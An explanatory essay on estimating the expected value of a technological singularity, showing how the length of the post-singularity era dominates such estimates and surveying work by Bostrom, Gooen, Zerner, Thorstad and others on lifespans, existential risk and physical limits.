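# The expected value of a technological singularity, and how it depends on the length of the era that follows

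## What does it mean to multiply happiness by years after the singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and technology advances very fast. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also outdo them at designing machines, so intelligent machines would build even more intelligent ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", as Thorstad recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, which forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) reserves the word for an infinite change in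 a finite time, and thinks that physics probably rules this out. Writers who put a value on the singularity usually use the word more loosely, to mean the launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and the burst of invention that would follow.

They make a rough estimate by multiplying how good a year of life would be after the singularity by the number of years the new era would last, then reducing the result for the chance that things go wrong.

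That last step makes the answer an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of 50 extra years of life, and otherwise none, has an expected value of five years. The usual unit for good years is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which comes from health economics. A QALY is one year of life weighted by how good it is, so a year in full health is one QALY and a year half as good is half a QALY. Writers on the singularity allow weights above one because they suppose that life could become better than it is now in full health.

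Which people's years to include in the sum is a moral question. The total view counts everyone's wellbeing, including that of people who may never exist, so a future is better simply for having more happy people. A person-affecting view counts only the wellbeing of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we choose. On this view, human extinction is terrible because it cuts short the lives of people already alive, and the loss doesn't include the happy people who would never be born.

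### The basic formula

If the singularity is T years from now and each year until then has value h0, those years have a total value of h0·T.

Afterwards the value per year changes to h1, and the era lasts D years. If the transition were certain to go well, the era would add h1·D. Let s be the chance that it does go well, and suppose that a failed transition ends everything, so that nothing of value follows year T. Failure then contributes zero, and the era is worth s·h1·D in expectation. Added together:

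G = h0·T + s·h1·D

Suppose the singularity is ten years off (T = 10) and has an 80% chance of going well (s = 0.8). A year of life now counts as one unit (h0 = 1) and a year afterwards is twice as good (h1 = 2). If the era lasts 1,000 years, G is 10 for the years of waiting plus 0.8 × 2 × 1,000 for the era, which is 1,610. If it lasts 1,000,000 years, G is 10 + 1,600,000, which is 1,600,010.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a more general version, drawing the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals its average height times its length. The basic formula is about the crudest such curve, with a low step lasting T years, then possibly a higher step lasting D years.

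Forethought's *Better Futures* similarly separates the odds from the quality. It multiplies the chance of avoiding a future of roughly zero value ("Surviving") by how good the future is if we do avoid one ("Flourishing", as a percentage of the best). If Surviving is 99% and Flourishing is 1%, the expected value of the future is 0.0099 of what it could be. Certain survival would raise that only to 0.01, while perfect flourishing would raise it to 0.99, an improvement almost 10,000 times as large. Likewise, when s is already high and h1 is far below what it could be, most of the room for improvement is in h1.

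### What has to hold for the sum to work

T is a single number, so the formula treats superintelligence as arriving all at once. Bostrom (2026) also uses a single launch date in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but grants that the real process may be gradual and expects the reasoning to carry over. Whether it does depends on how long the transition takes compared with D. Thorstad calculates that if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. A twenty-year transition is 2% of a thousand-year era and 0.002% of a million-year one, but half of a forty-year one. The formula also has no term for people dying or civilisation collapsing before superintelligence arrives.

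The value per year is constant in each period, although an average would work just as well. Increasing D from 1,000 years to 1,000,000 while leaving h1 at 2 assumes that the extra 999,000 years will be as good, on average, as the first thousand. That is a substantial assumption about happiness, and people in the field noticed it early. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring, and whether steady increases in fun would require exponential increases in intelligence.

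Multiplying happiness by years also assumes that the value of different years can be added. Ord says this requires value to be at least roughly quantitative and each piece of it to belong to a particular time. The total view meets both conditions, and so do some person-affecting views. A view that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not, because what one century contributes then depends on how many people live in all the others. A reader commenting on the LessWrong posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a more everyday version of this worry, objecting that ordinary people want things that QALYs miss, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they can understand. If someone wants the world not to end, it is hard to see how the value of fulfilling that wish could be divided among particular years.

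Finally, the era has to end. If D is infinite, G is infinite for any s above zero, and a 1% chance of a good transition has the same expected value as a 99% chance. Ord avoids this problem by considering only finite futures, however long. Uncertainty about when the era ends is a much smaller problem, because the expected length can replace D as long as longer eras are not systematically better or worse per year than shorter ones.

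### One person's happiness or everyone's

The symbol h1 can stand for one person's happiness in a year or for the happiness of a whole population, and the two readings give different models.

For one person, h0 and h1 are quality weights, G is a number of QALYs, and D ends when that person dies. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence. With superintelligence, it would be about 1,400 years if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. With D = 1,400, the example above gives G = 2,250 (ignoring the chance of dying in the first ten years). G stays at 2,250 even if civilisation lasts another million years after this person dies.

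For a population, h1 is the number of people times their average wellbeing, and D runs until civilisation ends. The unit is now one year of the whole present world's wellbeing. With a million-year era and an unchanged population, G is still 1,600,010. If the population also grows tenfold, which has no counterpart in the one-person model, h1 is 20 and G is 16,000,010.

The total view requires the population reading. A person-affecting view comes closer to adding up the one-person sums for everyone now alive, so their lifespans cap D. That cap may be high, however, so choosing the one-person reading does not by itself make D small. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that even a small chance of anti-ageing treatment or uploading (moving a mind onto a computer) could make the far future dominate a single person's expected wellbeing.

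### Where the calculation comes from

Early writing on the singularity contains the quantities needed to estimate its value but doesn't multiply them. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) raised the prospect of life lasting "not for a billion years, or ten-to-the-billionth years, but forever". He also counted 150,000 human deaths a day, which is about 55 million for each year of delay, and concluded that humanity's best chance lay in creating the singularity as fast as possible. In a mailing-list message of early 2001, *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, he listed stopping those deaths among the "primary moral drivers" of the singularity and mentioned having moved its expected date from 2025 to 2008. These texts give a T, a very large h1 and a reason to hurry, but their D is infinite, which leaves little useful arithmetic to do.

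Finite estimates of the number of potential future lives came from cosmology. Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, is the source of an estimate that each century of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies loses at least 10^46 potential human lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, cited that figure, offered more conservative ones, and argued that on the total view a future this large is a reason to put safety ahead of speed.

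Michael Anissimov's *Immortalist Utilitarianism* simply multiplies happiness by years and by a probability. The essay was out by June 2004, when a post on the longevity site Fight Aging!, *Utilitarianism And Superlongevity* (2004), recommended it. Anissimov supposes that an average person would trade five typical days for one five-minute peak experience, and assigns 1,000 "utiles" to each side of the trade. An 80-year life then comes to about 6 million utiles, and a 10,000-year life whose years are not much better comes to about 750 million.

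The essay reaches those 10,000 years through cryonics, the freezing of a body at death in the hope that later medicine can revive it, and treats superintelligence mainly as a danger. Anissimov gives revival a 0.1% chance and a cure for ageing after that a 10% chance, or 0.01% for both. This reduces the gain of 744 million utiles to an expected 74,400, still well above the roughly 10,000 that Anissimov allows for the cost of the insurance. In the notation above, h1 is about equal to h0, s is one in ten thousand, and D is 10,000 years. Anissimov supports that D with little more than a guess that everyone would eventually die in an accident or a war, but the conclusion depends on it. With a lifespan of 1,000 years, the expected gain would be about 6,900 utiles, and cryonics would not be worth the price.

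Two years later, people on the mailing lists were applying expected utility to the singularity itself. Goetz (2006), in *Re: Why playing it safe is the most dangerous thing*, compared a rushed singularity with a careful one. Goetz thought the careful route would almost certainly end badly, because people in power would get the technology first, while the rushed route had at least some chance of ending well. Goetz then proposed counting only the outcomes with positive value, treating people as gamblers who can always walk away from a life not worth living. The basic formula similarly scores a failed transition at zero. Counting only positive outcomes can favour the rushed option even where ordinary expected value favours the careful one. It also assumes that people in a bad future could leave it.

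Later writers applied the calculation to their own lives. Zerner, in *How much should we value life?*, reasons that even a 10% chance of living 100,000 years gives an expected lifespan of 10,000 years. Bostrom's 2026 paper gives the fullest version of this calculation, with death rates and quality weights before and after launch.

### Whether there will be a singularity at all

Everything so far assumes that the singularity arrives in year T. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks this is very unlikely, because it requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and such growth usually runs out. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014 only because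 a huge increase in spending made up for an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.

These figures describe human researchers. Thorstad argues that easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them, so artificial researchers would face the same decline. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much a very large and fast artificial workforce could find before the decline slowed it down. Hutter worries less about diminishing returns. He thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is disinclination, meaning that people choose not to go ahead, though he doesn't consider this very likely.

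Doubt of this kind enters the formula as one more probability. Let a be the chance that the singularity arrives at all, and N the number of years that life would otherwise go on at its present value. Then:

G = a·(h0·T + s·h1·D) + (1 − a)·h0·N

If a = 0.1, N = 1,000 and the other numbers stay as in the example, a thousand-year era gives a G of 161 + 900, or 1,061, most of which comes from the future without a singularity. A million-year era gives 160,001 + 900, and the future without a singularity contributes less than 1% of the total. A sceptic who accepts the million years would have to put a below about 0.06% for the future without a singularity to contribute more.

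Thorstad's argument may also bear less on the term a than it first appears to. Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion that leaves machines several orders of magnitude smarter than people, but the formula requires only that life gets better and lasts longer. If slow progress took fifty years to produce a cure for ageing, T would be later but s·h1·D would be the same.

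## Why does the length of the era outweigh the other inputs?

The length of the era, D, outweighs the other inputs because people know so much less about it. All three inputs have the same proportional effect on the value of the era after the singularity, which the basic formula gives as s·h1·D. Raising any of them by 1% raises the value by 1%, which is 16 in the thousand-year example (0.8 × 2 × 1,000 = 1,600).

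*Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa, 2025), a paper on biochemical models, distinguishes local from global sensitivity. Local sensitivity is how much the result responds to a small change in one input, and global sensitivity is how much it responds when the inputs vary over wide ranges. Local sensitivity can be rescaled to compare inputs with different units, by using the percentage change in the result for each 1% change in an input. In the thousand-year example, this rescaled sensitivity is 0.99 for s, h1 and D, and 0.006 for T. The first figure is slightly below 1 because G also includes the ten years of waiting.

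A local measure tells us what happens if the era lasts 1,010 years rather than 1,000. Nobody's uncertainty about D is that small.

### How much of the spread comes from each input

Suppose that h1 could be anywhere from 1 to 10, s anywhere from 0.1 to 0.95, and D anywhere from 100 years to a billion. Spread each one evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that D is as likely to fall between 100 and 1,000 years as between 100 million and a billion. Leaving out the years of waiting, the logarithm of the result is a sum:

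log G = log s + log h1 + log D

If the three inputs are independent, their variances add up. An even spread over w powers of ten has a variance of w²/12.

| Input | Range | Powers of ten | Variance of the logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.08 | 2% |
| s | 0.1 to 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 2% |
| D | 100 to 1,000,000,000 years | 7 | 4.08 | 96% |

The last column gives first-order Sobol' indices. Hossain and colleagues explain such an index as the expected reduction in variance from fixing one input. Learning the exact length of the era would therefore remove about 96% of the variance, and learning the exact chance of a good transition would remove about 2%.

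These shares depend heavily on the ranges, because the calculation squares their widths. If D could only be between 100 and 10,000 years, its share would be 67%. If it could only be between 100 and 1,000 years, its share would be 34%, and uncertainty about s and h1 would each matter about as much as uncertainty about D.

Taking logarithms treats a doubling as equally important whether it starts from a hundred or a billion. On the raw scale the inputs interact: a mistake about s costs little if the era lasts a century and a great deal if it lasts a billion years. With the same ranges, D acting alone causes about 48% of the variance in G itself, and D in combination with the other two causes another 46%. Adding these gives D's total-order index, which *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes as the share of variance that would remain if every other input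 could be fixed. For D it is about 94%, against about 30% each for s and h1. (The three add up to more than 100% because each includes the interactions.)

Both calculations assume that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful. Technology that could keep a civilisation going for a million years would probably also make those years better. In that case, long eras and high values of h1 would tend to occur together, and the results would be even more spread out.

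Astronomers have long used a similar product, the Drake equation, to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, N. It multiplies seven factors, the last of which, L, is the average number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Optimists about the other factors get answers so close to L that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, mention an "N ≈ L" school. Most estimates of the singularity's value are also close to the length of the era, D. In the example, s·h1 is 1.6, so the era's value is only a small multiple of D.

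But a lifetime doesn't always outweigh the other inputs. Sandberg and colleagues let L range from 100 years to 10 billion, evenly on a logarithmic scale. With their ranges, L would account for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of N if the fraction of habitable planets that develop life were known. But they consider that fraction uncertain by some 200 powers of ten, and including this uncertainty reduces L's share to less than 1%. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, still calls L the most important factor for practical purposes, because it limits how far a civilisation can spread. Unlike L's share of the variance, this importance would remain even if we knew L exactly.

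### The typical era and the average era

An expected value uses the mean of D, which can be very far from a typical value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the era lasts 100 years, a 9% chance that it lasts 10,000 and a 1% chance that it lasts a billion. The median is 100 years. The mean is

0.9 × 100 + 0.09 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 90 + 900 + 10,000,000

or about 10 million years, and 99.99% of it comes from the 1% case. If the 90% case lasted 200 years instead of 100, the median would double and the mean would rise by 90 years. If the chance of a billion years were half a percent instead of one, the median would stay the same and the mean would fall by half. Someone who uses the mean here is in effect reporting the longest case multiplied by its probability, and that probability is probably the number they know least about.

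The even logarithmic spread has the same property to a lesser degree. Its median is about 316,000 years and its mean is about 62 million. The top power of ten, from 100 million to a billion years, has a seventh of the probability but accounts for 90% of the mean.

Sandberg and colleagues found a similar gap. In their main calculation, the mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million and the median was 0.32. They argue that the apparent absence of aliens seems puzzling because people usually enter a single best guess for each factor. In their toy example, the chance that a star has intelligent life is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Entering 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 inhabited ones and has almost no chance of being empty. Drawing each factor at random from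 its range gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time.

The best guesses in the toy case give the correct average, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. But they describe the likely outcome poorly. Similarly, entering a D of 10 million years in the basic formula gives the correct expected value for the three-case example, even though 10 million years is not one of the three cases and the era has a 99% chance of being far shorter.

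### Gooen's model

Ozzie Gooen used ranges for the inputs instead of single numbers. Gooen built the model in Guesstimate, a tool Gooen created, which repeatedly draws a random value from each input's range and computes the result. The model estimated how many QALYs a completely selfish person could expect in scenarios where a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, takes control. It did not compare these scenarios with a future without AGI.

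Gooen gave such a person about a 0.25% chance of living indefinitely in a good way and about a 0.16% chance of living indefinitely in a bad way. In nearly all the remaining cases, the person dies. The 90% confidence interval for the result was about −300 to 1,600 QALYs.

Gooen concluded that if a good outcome for AGI is worth about 1,000 QALYs to a selfish person, a year of hard work on AI safety isn't worthwhile for that person, because one person's work changes the odds of that outcome too little. Selfish people who knew about the risk might do best not to worry about it. But anyone who expects more than about 50 QALYs from AGI can expect most of their life's value to come after it, which Gooen found useful to remember when giving up a chocolate bar.

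Gooen had expected a gigantic number, but the first estimate was only 420 QALYs because the model used hyperbolic discounting, which counts later years for less but lets their weight fall more and more slowly. Lives in the good cases were so long that discounting changed the result by less than 20% only if the discount rate was below 10^-13. A commenter objected that the model gave a 100% probability to the claim that selfish people should discount at all. Gooen agreed and allowed at least a 1% chance that a rational selfish person would accept a rate of 10^-13 or lower, which raised the expected total to 100 million QALYs.

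If the chance was exactly 1%, the new case must be worth about 10 billion QALYs, so one unlikely case accounts for almost all of the mean, as in the three-case example. The new case also reverses the advice about safety work. Improving an expected total of 100 million QALYs by one part in a million adds 100 QALYs, which easily justifies a year of work. Gooen called the sensitivity "kind of alarming" and decided to pay more attention to confidence intervals than to means.

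An even larger correction came when Gooen, who had taken six billion years as the limit set by the universe, learned that useful computation might remain possible for 10^2500 years. A note now at the top of the post calls the model and its conclusions "somewhat outdated", which Gooen says was one of the hoped-for results of publishing it. That seems the right attitude, because the interval from −300 to 1,600 left out the possibility that the discounting was wrong, which mattered more than everything inside the interval.

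### Zerner's estimate

Zerner's figure of 10,000 expected years first appeared in the post *Is driving worth the risk* (2021). The usual American value of a life is $10 million, or about 50 more years at $200,000 each. At that value, the risk of death from a year of driving costs about $250 for a careful driver with a quarter of the average risk. Zerner then assumed a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives this century and 100,000 years of life if it does, each worth $100,000. These assumptions raise the value of a life to $1 billion and the cost of a year of driving to $25,000, which Zerner thought was probably too much to justify driving. With 1,000 expected years, the cost would be $2,500, and driving would be worth it.

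Zerner's longer essay, *How much should we value life?*, spends much more effort on the probabilities, taking them from surveys of AI researchers and then adjusting them. It arrives at three sets of numbers:

| Version | Chance of living to the singularity | Chance that it is good | Years afterwards | Value of each year | Value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 90% | 60% | 100,000 | $500,000 | $27 billion |
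| Pessimistic | 10% | 10% | 10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| Revised | 60% | 40% | 100,000 | $500,000 | $12 billion |

The revised version accounts for nuclear war and similar disasters before the singularity, and for experts underestimating how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Zerner also gives cryonics a 30% chance of working, so someone who has signed up for it loses only 70% of the value, or $8.4 billion, by dying early.

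Rounding the value of a life to $10 billion, Zerner concludes that the Covid risk of eating indoors costs about $400 a time, even for a healthy, vaccinated 30-year-old with a 0.004% chance of dying if infected. Cryonics, which had seemed wacky, becomes well worth paying for. Zerner also puts the cost of driving at $10 a mile, or $2.50 for a careful driver, but these figures are ten times too low. At one death per 100 million miles, the cost is $100 a mile, or $25 for the careful driver.

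Even a tenfold error is small compared with the uncertainty about D. Zerner found no expert estimates of how long people would live after the singularity, so he considered values from a hundred years to a trillion and chose 100,000 as a conservative figure. He noted that even a 0.1% chance of living 10 billion years contributes 10 million expected years. He kept the 100,000 figure, but using 10 million would have raised the result a hundredfold, from $12 billion to $1.2 trillion. All the work on the probabilities reduced the result by a factor of 2.25.

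The probabilities seem to matter most in the table only because Zerner let D vary so little. The initial value is 270 times the pessimistic one, and the two probabilities differ by a combined factor of 54, while D differs by a factor of only ten. A commenter noticed this and called the detailed analysis of the other factors "moot", since post-singularity life expectancy alone "could easily vary by ten orders of magnitude". A sufficiently long but physically possible lifespan, such as 100 trillion years, could justify almost any precaution. The commenter proposed discounting later years to address this, and Zerner conceded having got lost in the details.

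### The size of the total and the choice

The commenter was right about the total, but "moot" is too strong when the estimate is used to make a decision. Suppose there are two ways to launch superintelligence in the same year and at the same cost, one with an 80% chance of going well and one with a 90% chance. If h1 is 2 and the era lasts 1,000 years, they are worth 1,600 and 1,800. If it lasts a million years, they are worth 1.6 million and 1.8 million. The safer launch is 12.5% better in both cases because D multiplies both values and cancels out, so this decision depends entirely on s, even though s caused only 2% of the variance in the total.

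The same method works for comparing Zerner's precautions with one another. Giving up restaurants and giving up driving protect the same future years, so the one that avoids more risk of death per dollar of cost or inconvenience is the better choice whatever D is.

D does matter when what someone gives up is not part of the product, as when Zerner weighs a car's convenience today against years after the singularity. Even then, it matters only up to a point. On the figures in *Is driving worth the risk*, each expected year of future life adds $2.50 to the annual cost of driving. Someone who would pay $5,000 a year to have a car should therefore drive if they expect fewer than 2,000 years and stop if they expect more. With a 10% chance of reaching the era after the singularity, the threshold is a lifespan of 20,000 years. Raising the lifespan from 100,000 years to a billion makes the total 10,000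 times larger but doesn't change the decision, because 100,000 years is already enough reason for this person to stop driving.

Another limit is how much money a person has. A second commenter on Zerner's essay might pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, but would not pay the same to avoid a 0.01% chance just because life expectancy had become 100 times longer. There are many ways to buy a 0.01% reduction in risk, and paying that much for each could bankrupt someone. Zerner replied that the value of life after the singularity would overwhelm this concern. That value might justify spending nearly everything on staying alive, but someone already doing so couldn't spend more if D were larger.

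## How long could the era after the singularity last?

People disagree about D partly because they measure different things. Bostrom's 1,400 years is how long one person could expect to live. The six billion years in Gooen's first model was a limit on how long anything could last in this universe. When h1 stands for a whole population, D is how long civilisation survives, which falls between the two. A civilisation can't outlast its supply of energy, and people would probably not live long without a civilisation to look after them. Physics therefore sets the upper limit on D, but in most models something else ends the era long before that.

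### A person's life

Today the yearly chance of dying rises steeply with age, which is why hardly anyone reaches 110. If medicine could stop that rise, the average length of life would depend only on the death rate. Let m1 be a person's chance of dying in any one year after the singularity, and L the number of years they can expect to live. Someone who gets through a year faces the same death rate as before, so they can still expect L more years. Therefore

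L = 1 + (1 − m1)·L

which gives L = 1/m1. (This counts the year of death as a full year, which makes almost no difference here.)

In developed countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom uses 0.07%. If that rate stayed constant, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). The two ends of the range give 2,000 and 1,250 years.

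Most people would not live that long, because a few very long lives raise the average. The chance of surviving t years is about e^(−m1·t), so half of all people would die within 990 years and 3% would live past 5,000.

Bostrom calls the figure conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. Each tenfold fall in the death rate makes expected life ten times longer. Zerner's figure of 100,000 years therefore implies an annual death rate of one in 100,000, about a seventieth of the current rate for healthy 20-year-olds.

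Mind uploading could lengthen life much more. A person who existed as software could keep backups and, after an accident, restart from the latest one, losing only the memories formed since. Suppose someone keeps copies in two places, each with a 0.07% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces a lost copy at the end of the year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both copies in a given year is 0.0007², or about one in two million, so the expected life is about two million years. A third copy would raise the expected life to nearly three billion years.

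Independence is a lot to assume. A war, a fault in shared software or the collapse of whoever runs the machines could destroy every copy at once. If such an event has a 0.01% chance of happening each year, nobody can expect to live more than 10,000 years, however many copies they keep. With good backups, then, a person's life expectancy depends mainly on how stable their civilisation is. (It also depends on whether a restored copy is the same person, which is a matter of dispute.)

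### A civilisation's survival

Estimates of the risk to civilisation usually cover a century. Suppose civilisation has a constant chance c of ending in any one century. The yearly hazard λ then satisfies e^(−100λ) = 1 − c, and the expected length of the era is 1/λ, or −100/ln(1 − c) years. When c is small, this is close to 100/c years.

| Risk per century | Expected length | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
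|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 550 years | 1 in 80 million |
| 10% | 950 years | 1 in 38,000 |
| 1% | 9,950 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 99% |

Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) also cites a 2008 conference survey with a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100, and uses 20% per century as a round figure for the pessimistic view.

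Putting these numbers directly into D would count some of the danger twice, because Ord attributes a 10% risk to AI alone, and s in the basic formula already accounts for the chance of a failed transition. D should reflect only the risk that remains once the singularity has gone well.

Uncertainty about the annual risk of extinction also matters, because it makes the expected era longer than the average risk would imply. The *Stern Review*, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which implies an expected 1,000 years. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. Most of those years come from the lower rate. Averaging the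 two rates first would give only about 1,800 years.

Even so, a very small constant risk makes the longest futures unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk per thousand years. Civilisation would then last 100 million years on average, but its chance of lasting a billion would be about 0.0045%.

### The time of perils

If the risk stayed at 20% per century, civilisation could expect to last about 450 more years. Anyone who believes that the risk is this high and that the future is likely to be very long must therefore expect the risk to fall. The time of perils hypothesis, which many writers trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that the risk will fall. On this view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but will be fairly safe if it gets through this period.

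In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models the idea as a high risk per century for some number of centuries, followed by a low one. Suppose the risk is 20% per century at first and 0.01% later. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, civilisation has a 64% chance of surviving it and can then expect to last another million years, so the safe period adds about 640,000 years to the expected total. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the safe period adds about 107,000 years. If it lasts fifty, the chance of survival is 0.0014% and the safe period adds about 14 years. A long expected future therefore requires the risk to become very low, and to do so soon.

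Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall in risk is weak. Pessimists believe the risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning, the risk should rise.

One hope is that humanity will become wiser. Ord suggests that civilisation as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that unity would give governments only a limited amount of extra reason to reduce existential risk. If a country with 5% of the world's people became part of a single world government, that government would look after twenty times as many people, and so would have twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. For India or China, which each have over 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Even a factor of twenty is much smaller than the factor of 2,000 by which risk would fall if it went from 20% to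 0.01%.

Another hope is that wealth will bring safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model, people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the risk in this model, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technologies such as engineered pathogens and rogue AI. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others. Thorstad argues that settling other planets would do little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI, the dangers that worry people most, according to an EA Forum *Summary* of the paper.

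These are strong objections to the idea that ordinary progress will make the world thousands of times safer. But the argument most relevant to the singularity is that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote.

Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He thinks some of the reduction could come without superintelligence, for example from cheap ways to detect and block pathogens everywhere, or from local production that lets an economy regrow after a disaster. With superintelligence, aligned AI could also stop misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

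Rendall adds that superintelligence poses a different kind of danger from asteroids or nuclear war. Asteroids threaten us for as long as we live near them, so the risk accumulates. People might face the danger of launching superintelligence only once, and treating it as a yearly risk exaggerates the total. Rendall sees a 5 or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence without rivals, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called it a subjective judgement but was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

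In the basic formula, superintelligence has already arrived and gone well by the time D begins. That makes a low risk more plausible than it is in the futures Thorstad considers. But a launch could go well without making the world safe for a million years. For the era to last an expected million years, the risk from all causes together, including weapons nobody has invented yet, must average one in a million a year. Rendall accepts that some risk might persist unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. If many governments and companies had their own superintelligences, the era could be short even after a good launch.

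For the era to last a million years, the risks that humans create would have to fall until the total risk of extinction was about as low as it is for an ordinary species. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and that a typical species lasts between one and ten million. If the risk is constant, a lifespan of 300,000 years corresponds to a risk of about 0.03% per century, and a lifespan of one to ten million years corresponds to between 0.01% and 0.001%. The commenter argued that if the risk was low in the past and is high now, a return to a low level is no stranger than a permanent rise. Another commenter replied that the risk could also rise and fall repeatedly, or jump suddenly and stay high. The first then conceded that history alone might justify odds of up to about 1,000 to 1 against a short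 time of perils.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. A 1% chance of a million-year future adds 10,000 years to the expected length, over twenty times what a constant risk of 20% allows. Thorstad responded in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), that the hypothesis combines several strong claims: the risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even 10^-5. Yetter-Chappell answered that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works. But the number matters, because a 10^-5 chance of a million-year future adds only ten years.

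The risk could also keep falling instead of settling at a low level. If it started at 10% and halved every century, civilisation would have an 81% chance of never ending in such a catastrophe. The expected length would then be infinite unless physics imposed a limit. Thorstad says that anyone who assumes the risk will fall has to explain why, since the usual view is that technology causes the risk and is advancing rapidly.

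### What physics allows

The Sun is slowly getting brighter. As Earth warms, rainwater may react faster with rocks and remove more carbon dioxide from the air, so plants will eventually run short of carbon dioxide or overheat. In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that photosynthesis would end in 100 million years. Ten years later, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.5 billion years.

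Recent estimates are longer. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham et al., 2024) found that if carbon dioxide's reaction with rocks depends only weakly on temperature, the gas won't run out, and land plants could survive for 1.6 to 1.86 billion years before the heat kills them. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) used a three-dimensional climate model to estimate how long plants could last if limited by carbon dioxide or by heat. If carbon dioxide is the limit, they last 1.35 billion years on the usual assumption that they need ten parts per million, and 1.84 billion if some can live on one part per million. If heat is the limit, most land plants die after 1.68 billion years and the rest by 1.87 billion. Earth may lose its oceans around the same time, though model estimates range from 1.1 to 2.2 billion years from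 now. In about five billion years the Sun will become a red giant and probably engulf the planet.

After more than forty years of research, the longest estimate is about 19 times as long as the first. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about civilisation's own risks. The estimates also assume that nobody intervenes, but a civilisation able to survive for a billion years could probably shade its planet or leave it.

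A civilisation that left Earth could draw energy from stars until the last ones burn out, which should happen in about 100 trillion years. It could expect to last that long only if its risk of ending were about one in a trillion per century. After that, it could use stored energy. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a civilisation in an expanding universe can collect only a finite amount of energy, but that this is enough in principle to support life with a metabolism like ours for more than 10^50 years. They put the ultimate limit on how long a civilisation could last at more than 10^50 to 10^100 years, depending on cosmology and biology, but add that matter may decay first.

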